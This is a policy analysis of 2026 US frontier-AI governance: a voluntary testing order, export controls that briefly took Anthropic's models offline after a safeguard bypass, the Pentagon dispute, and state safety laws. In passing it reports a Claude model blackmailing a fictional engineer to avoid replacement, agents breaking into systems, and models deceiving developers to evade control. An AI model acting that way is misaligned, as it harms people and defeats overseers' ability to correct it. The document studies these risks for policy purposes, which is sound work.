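The first explanation fits Trump's own words best, although scheduling may have contributed. Even so, fear of compulsory licensing is a strange reason to reject this text. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full, and the draft stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licensing. Sacks was therefore objecting mainly to what the order might lead to.

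Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concluded that voluntary cooperation should be the minimum but was the most this administration would accept. They acknowledged that a 90-day wait puts participating companies at a real disadvantage, because they release their models later than companies that do not take part. But they warned that without an agreed process, the government would keep getting access through private arrangements and might overreact after a serious attack.

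Trump's supporters were divided too. That week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others sent Trump a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

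Work on testing continued without a signed order. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reported that CAISI was already forming a task force with other agencies to run classified evaluations.

### What the order of 2 June provides

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Its text was almost the same as the leaked draft. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Also on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, after weeks of work with its partners and the government.

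The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models. It works in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified benchmarks of the model's advanced cyber abilities.
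3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview, giving selected defenders access before anyone else. The order makes that approach available to every developer and gives the government a part in choosing the defenders. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use this role to favour some companies over others, since those left out would be less prepared for new attacks.

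A developer can decline at any point. The order sets no pass mark and does not say what should happen if the government finds a serious danger, so the developer could release the model anyway. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

That clause does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or take away powers that the government has under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the clause does not cover export controls and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models.

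The order's other main provision directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with the NSA and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is needed because a model that finds thousands of flaws can overwhelm the people who have to repair them. In a letter to Cairncross published by the Office of Rep. Latta, members of Congress had asked for a plan to handle this problem.

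Most of the remaining duties fall on the government. Agencies must improve their own defences, hire more specialists and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

### The unpublished framework

The White House began recruiting companies before the details were ready. In June, it pressed Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

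On 3 August, an official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in tests or when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

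Publishing detailed cyber tests could show attackers which methods work and let developers train models to do well on the tests, so there is good reason to keep them secret. But the White House could publish the basic rules, such as how long reviews take and who sees the results, without revealing any test. The public currently cannot tell which models the government has reviewed under the framework or whether a review has ever changed a release.

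Secrecy may also cause problems inside AI companies. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* noted that most lab staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they are training meets the threshold. The critic also doubted that the intelligence agencies could do much to make a model safer in 30 days.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework appeared only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident in September. These incidents raise the question of whether a model might break into a system when nobody intended it to, but a benchmark of hacking ability can only show whether the model is able to. Developers need to test for unintended break-ins to detect loss of control, and the order does not ask for such tests.

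### First step or substitute for law

The order was still a notable change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rules and resisted anything that might slow AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) described it as a departure from a deregulatory approach. Anthropic's evidence was a major reason for the order. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the plan to concern about powerful models such as Mythos Preview, and officials had spent weeks negotiating the plan.

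Anthropic had been warning officials about biological weapons since 2023, but those warnings had much less effect on how officials treated AI developers. Its evidence about biological weapons came mainly from written plans, whereas Mythos Preview had found real flaws in software the government uses, so officials could see the danger without relying on a forecast.

People who regard the order as a first step can point to several gains. The NSA has classified information and expertise in hacking that CAISI may lack. The government now has a procedure for deciding which models are dangerous enough to examine, and a future Congress could make that procedure compulsory. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Sacks evidently also thought it could lead to compulsory review, which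 is why he opposed it.

The shorter review period may also make the system easier to run. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for building on the order so that the public does not have to take safety claims on trust. It also gives the example of NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework, which gained force without a new law when officials built it into the annual security audits of federal agencies in 2016. This is encouraging, but those agencies already had a legal duty to undergo audits, and AI developers have no similar federal duty for officials to build on.

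Critics see the order as a substitute for law. Jones Walker argues that it has "the shape of oversight" but provides no power to refuse approval. The firm also takes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign that the administration saw review as a burden on competitiveness, because cutting a real safeguard by two-thirds would have been a serious concession.

The order may not change much in practice. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It describes the order largely as an extension of that practice to more agencies. Meta is not among those companies, so persuading it to take part would be a clear improvement. But a voluntary system is weakest when a developer refuses to join, and that developer's models may well be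 the ones that most need testing.

So far, the critics have the better case. The order would make sense even if China had no AI industry, so it is more than a competition measure, but it is not a binding risk rule because it places no legal duty on developers. Its review also covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Anthropic called for compulsory testing across all these risks the same month. The view that the order is a first step would be more convincing if the White House published the basic rules, extended testing to other dangers and asked Congress for the power to make testing compulsory.

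## Security powers used against Anthropic in 2026

When Trump signed the voluntary testing order in June 2026, his administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

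In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both limits were purely contractual. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model.

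On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both dangerous and indispensable to the military.

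Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, making it the first American business to receive that label.

### What the courts have decided

On 27 August, Lin struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

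A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This designation rests on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, including the danger that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the department could reasonably worry that a later version would fail during an operation.

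The two courts also disagreed about free speech. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at sabotage and deception and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

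On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

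The Pentagon used a security law against Anthropic because the company had limited what its model could be used for. The dispute had nothing to do with China or stolen models.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the administration used a different security power against Anthropic. On 9 June, the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

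Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported the problem to the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials told him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had recently given more organisations access to its earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

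At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or give any foreigner access to it. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched both models off.

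The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can also notify a single company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment, and BIS has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

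- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used this power before.
- A BIS regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can require a licence if it considers that risk unacceptable.

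The letter also used the doctrine of deemed exports. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore counts as an export to Canada. Permanent residents are exempt.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Many businesses also build Claude into their own software, so the person using it may not be Anthropic's direct customer. The order took effect immediately, and violating it risked criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to disable both models for everyone.

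The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because that was the tool they had. This is probably right, since officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, and someone worried only about foreign users would not ask for that.

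### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was weak in at least one respect, because people who use Claude send a prompt and get an answer but never receive the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on the basis that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

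The order was also much broader than the regulation it relied on, which concerns military intelligence services in a few named countries. Lutnick used that regulation to require licences for every foreigner, including citizens of close allies who had no connection to any government.

Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible basis. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information, for instance about software for cyberattacks. But this would justify controlling only those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

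A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

### Conflicting accounts

Officials said Anthropic's attitude was as much of a problem as the weakness itself. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and had acted reluctantly when he refused. Sacks denied that the action was connected to the Pentagon dispute. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's response had destroyed trust. Another official, who said some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance, criticized the company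 more bluntly in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

People close to Anthropic disputed nearly all of this.

| Question | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When did officials raise the problem? | They spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the model withdrawn | They called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the weakness nor withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |
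| Was Amodei available? | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Should Anthropic have released Fable 5? | It knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| How serious was the weakness? | It gave users a working "cyber weapon" | Weaker models could do the same things |

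There is better evidence about the weakness than about who said what on the telephone, which outsiders cannot settle. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one of those flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

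Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The administration published no evidence to the contrary.

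Officials still had some reason to take the report seriously. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release, and at least five other companies had called officials with concerns. A short pause to check the report would have been reasonable. The worldwide licence requirement went much further than the available evidence supported, and it was imposed "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

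In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to stop a release, but argued that officials should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

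### The settlement of 30 June

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and for its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

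Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the method Amazon had reported. It said the classifier stopped the method in over 99% of cases but would also block more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to be offline for more than two weeks.

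When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- **Testing before release.** Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. They will also be able to test the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious ways round its safeguards and patterns of misuse. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
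- **Joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

None of these commitments is enforceable as published. Anthropic announced them in a blog post that sets no penalties or deadlines and names nobody to judge whether the company has kept them. The testing commitment also does not specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify, and it does not give the government the right to stop a release if a test goes badly.

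Lutnick's June letter records a vaguer promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The government could therefore respond to a broken promise with new export controls, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its commitments whether or not a court could enforce them. But the government could use the same threat just as effectively to press demands unrelated to safety.

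Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a safeguard failure is. They propose judging a failure by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. Officials could have used a scale like this on 12 June to check whether weaker models gave the same help. The scores would be more credible if someone other than the developers assigned them.

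### A binding order without a rule

The June order took a frontier model off the market within hours, under threat of prosecution, which the voluntary testing order could not do. It was not mainly a competition measure. It would make sense even if China had no AI industry, because a hostile intelligence service can misuse a hacking tool it did not build.

The order was not a binding risk rule, since it did not require Anthropic or any other developer to test a model, disclose a danger or meet a safety standard. The government published no criteria for deciding which models were too dangerous, so other companies could not look up how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect.

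Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised these gaps with Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had used, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether he had followed the process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. That process includes consultation between agencies and public notice.

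An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, but did not think any other company's model had reached that level yet. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare defy the White House.

Some evidence suggests this was correct. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, another American developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The order of 2 June explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing, but after Anthropic's experience, a developer might well doubt that it was free to refuse a voluntary review.

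### Whether Anthropic's own arguments helped

Anthropic had told officials for three years that frontier models matter to national security. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". It then supported the Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of some weights as well as chips. In December 2025, its head of national security suggested restricting Chinese companies' access to American frontier models. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay that used Mythos Preview as the "emblematic example" of the threat, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

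The request about model weights probably mattered little, though it is the most obvious link. Controls on weights are meant to keep people from getting a complete copy of a model. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers while people used it, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. The Trump administration had also abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, and Lutnick relied on other powers.

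Anthropic's warnings about distillation may be more useful to the government. The company has often said that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department will probably argue that because models can be copied this way, giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing the technology inside it. The essay calls this argument unconvincing because export rules do not treat the possibility of extracting technology as a release. But it is the best available answer to the objection that using a model is not an export, and Anthropic helped make it familiar.

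The reasons to think the government would have acted anyway are stronger. Both powers were several years old, and BIS was already using "is informed" letters against chip sales. Security agencies could judge Mythos Preview by what it had done, without relying on Anthropic's rhetoric. The Pentagon had also shown in February that officials would use a security law against Anthropic even when the company was arguing for restrictions on military use.

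The government's choice of target is harder to explain by danger alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Amazon had found, yet the government left it available. When the government imposed the controls, Hegseth celebrated them as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Neither fact proves that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, and officials did think Mythos was more capable than any other model. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can rule out spite.

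On balance, Anthropic's arguments made the order easier to defend but did not cause it. They also made it hard for the company to object to the government treating its most powerful model as a security matter. It could object only to how the government had done so, a question it had paid much less attention to before 2026. Its 2025 submission, for instance, proposed no protection for a developer that officials treated unfairly.

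Amodei's June essay called for protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal includes safeguards against agency overreach. After the controls ended, the company asked for legislation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that if the government won't consider broader safety rules, private orders to individual companies may be its only tool for dealing with the next dangerous model.

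## State transparency laws and the 2026 proposal for a federal power to block models

In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Both states justified the laws mainly as protection for the public, and passed them before the federal government had decided whether AI was a national security problem. Anthropic supported both laws, and in June 2026 it proposed giving the federal government the power to block dangerous models.

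### The ten-year moratorium

Congress nearly blocked the state laws before they were passed. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the ban a condition for states to receive money from a federal broadband programme.

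Amodei criticised the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June. He opened with a test in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, an example of loss of control that involves no foreign adversary. He argued that ten years was far too long to freeze state law in such a fast-moving field, and that a moratorium without a federal standard would leave the country with no rules at either level. He sympathised with the worry that a mix of state laws could weaken America's position against China, and noted that he supported chip controls to protect that position.

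The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had also objected to it, so Anthropic's opposition was probably only a small part of the reason. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's took effect on schedule.

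### The transparency proposal of July 2025

Six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that Congress or a state could adopt. Anthropic suggested that the law cover developers with revenue of around $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. These developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including weapons of mass destruction and harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. They would also have to publish a system card for each new model.

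The proposal would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework. Existing whistleblower protections could then cover an employee who exposed the lie, because the employee would be reporting a crime or civil violation. Anthropic did not ask for outside audits or a power to stop a release. But the proposal would have put a legal duty on Anthropic itself, which none of the thirty requests in its March 2025 submission to the White House clearly did.

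### California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, with much less hesitation than it had shown over SB 1047 a year earlier. Governor Newsom signed it three weeks later, and it has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its main requirements are:

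- Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
- Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Large ones must include a summary of their risk assessments.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
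- Large developers must regularly send that office summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- Developers may not punish staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, even if no attacker is involved.

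SB 53 is a binding risk rule because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The rule is mild, though. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The law also lets each company write its own framework, so a developer could promise very little, as Anthropic had warned in October 2024.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it still preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on one. It also argued that the bill would require what Anthropic and several rivals already did voluntarily, so they would not be tempted to disclose less in order to compete. That is a fair argument for the law, and it also means that SB 53 was less of a burden for Anthropic than for a rival that published nothing.

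Anthropic was slower to support New York's RAISE Act. When the state legislature passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said Anthropic had not taken a position. He worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Anthropic welcomed the result when she signed it in December.

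The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits partly address the weakness in SB 53, because an outside party checks whether the developer has kept its promises. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass all three laws.

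### Public safety as the main reason

The findings at the start of SB 53 warn of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They present incident reports as a way to tell public authorities about dangers to public safety. They do not cite competition with China as a reason for the law. A later provision allows developers to withhold information from the public on grounds that include national security.

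Hochul likewise presented the RAISE Act as protection the federal government had failed to provide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government had opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

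These laws show that American legislators could accept binding rules on AI risk without treating the problem as a contest between countries. They were easier to pass than a federal testing law would be because they mostly require paperwork from companies. Their effect will depend on how officials use them. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

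### What the Advanced AI Framework would require

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and chip controls "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He thought the evidence had changed, especially since Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. He now took the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aeroplanes, as his model for regulation.

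The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published with Amodei's essay, would cover more developers than SB 53. Its computing threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would still qualify if it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, which could avoid the heaviest duties in SB 53. An agency would review these thresholds at least once a year.

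Covered developers would test for the four catastrophic risks Anthropic identified, publish a framework naming the executive responsible for it, and certify each year that they had followed the framework. They would also publish a system card for each release that was materially more capable than earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

Every six months, developers would publish a report on the overall risk from their models. The report would cover risks from models used only inside the company, which matters because a model could sabotage research long before any customer used it. Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion.

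Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include the theft of model weights and a loss of control that injures someone. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk. Officials would therefore learn of some failures of control before anyone was hurt. The 15-day limit matches California's but is much longer than New York's 72 hours.

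Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start working with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports, ask questions, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's risk estimate. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

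The framework is very different from the March 2025 submission, which had one conditional sentence on compulsory testing and barely mentioned loss of control. Most of the duties in the framework's first half fall on developers, who must test for four risks, including loss of control. Anthropic still uses security arguments, for instance about states stealing model weights, but it justifies regulation mainly by the harm a dangerous product could do to the public.

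### How the government could stop a model

Anthropic was less definite about the power to block models. It offered a range of options that legislators could combine, and suggested they might start with a lighter version. Under the main option, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
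- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model that people were already using.

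Anthropic also listed ways to limit this power. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, with temporary orders allowed in an emergency. It might be allowed to act only in the four situations above, and not on its own assessment of the risk. It should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers should be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. Anthropic published these ideas two days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which had none of these protections.

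The limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But if the agency could act only in the four situations, it could not respond when intelligence agencies discovered a dangerous ability that a competent evaluator had missed, as long as the developer had filed its reports. A short emergency order, subject to review by a judge, would cover this case without giving officials a general power to overrule evaluators.

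### Whether such rules favour large companies

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already made this accusation in October 2025, when he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

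Amodei replied at the time that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models have some duties under the law. But few startups can afford to train such models, and the fines apply only to large developers.

The objection is stronger when applied to companies about to cross the threshold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyses a similar proposal that OpenAI published in June, warns that audits and compulsory tests could impose a cost on startups trying to enter the frontier tier. Whether this would entrench the leading companies depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and tests.

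Anthropic's thresholds address much of this concern. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer just over the $1 billion threshold would spend about 1% of its research budget on it. Compliance would burden a large developer with few safety staff more than it would burden Anthropic, which already publishes system cards. This would give Anthropic an advantage, mainly over rivals that have spent less on safety.

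### The parts that nobody can measure yet

Khan also objected that OpenAI's proposal relied on tests that do not exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. The proposal did not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depended on the term. Khan warned that if Congress displaced state laws before the new tests were ready, there could be a period with no working rules.

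Anthropic's framework borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk and defines what counts as an incident, but it does not specify how much risk is "significant" enough to justify blocking a model. An evaluator who found a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic could not tell from the text whether that was enough to block the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the science of evaluation is young and that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

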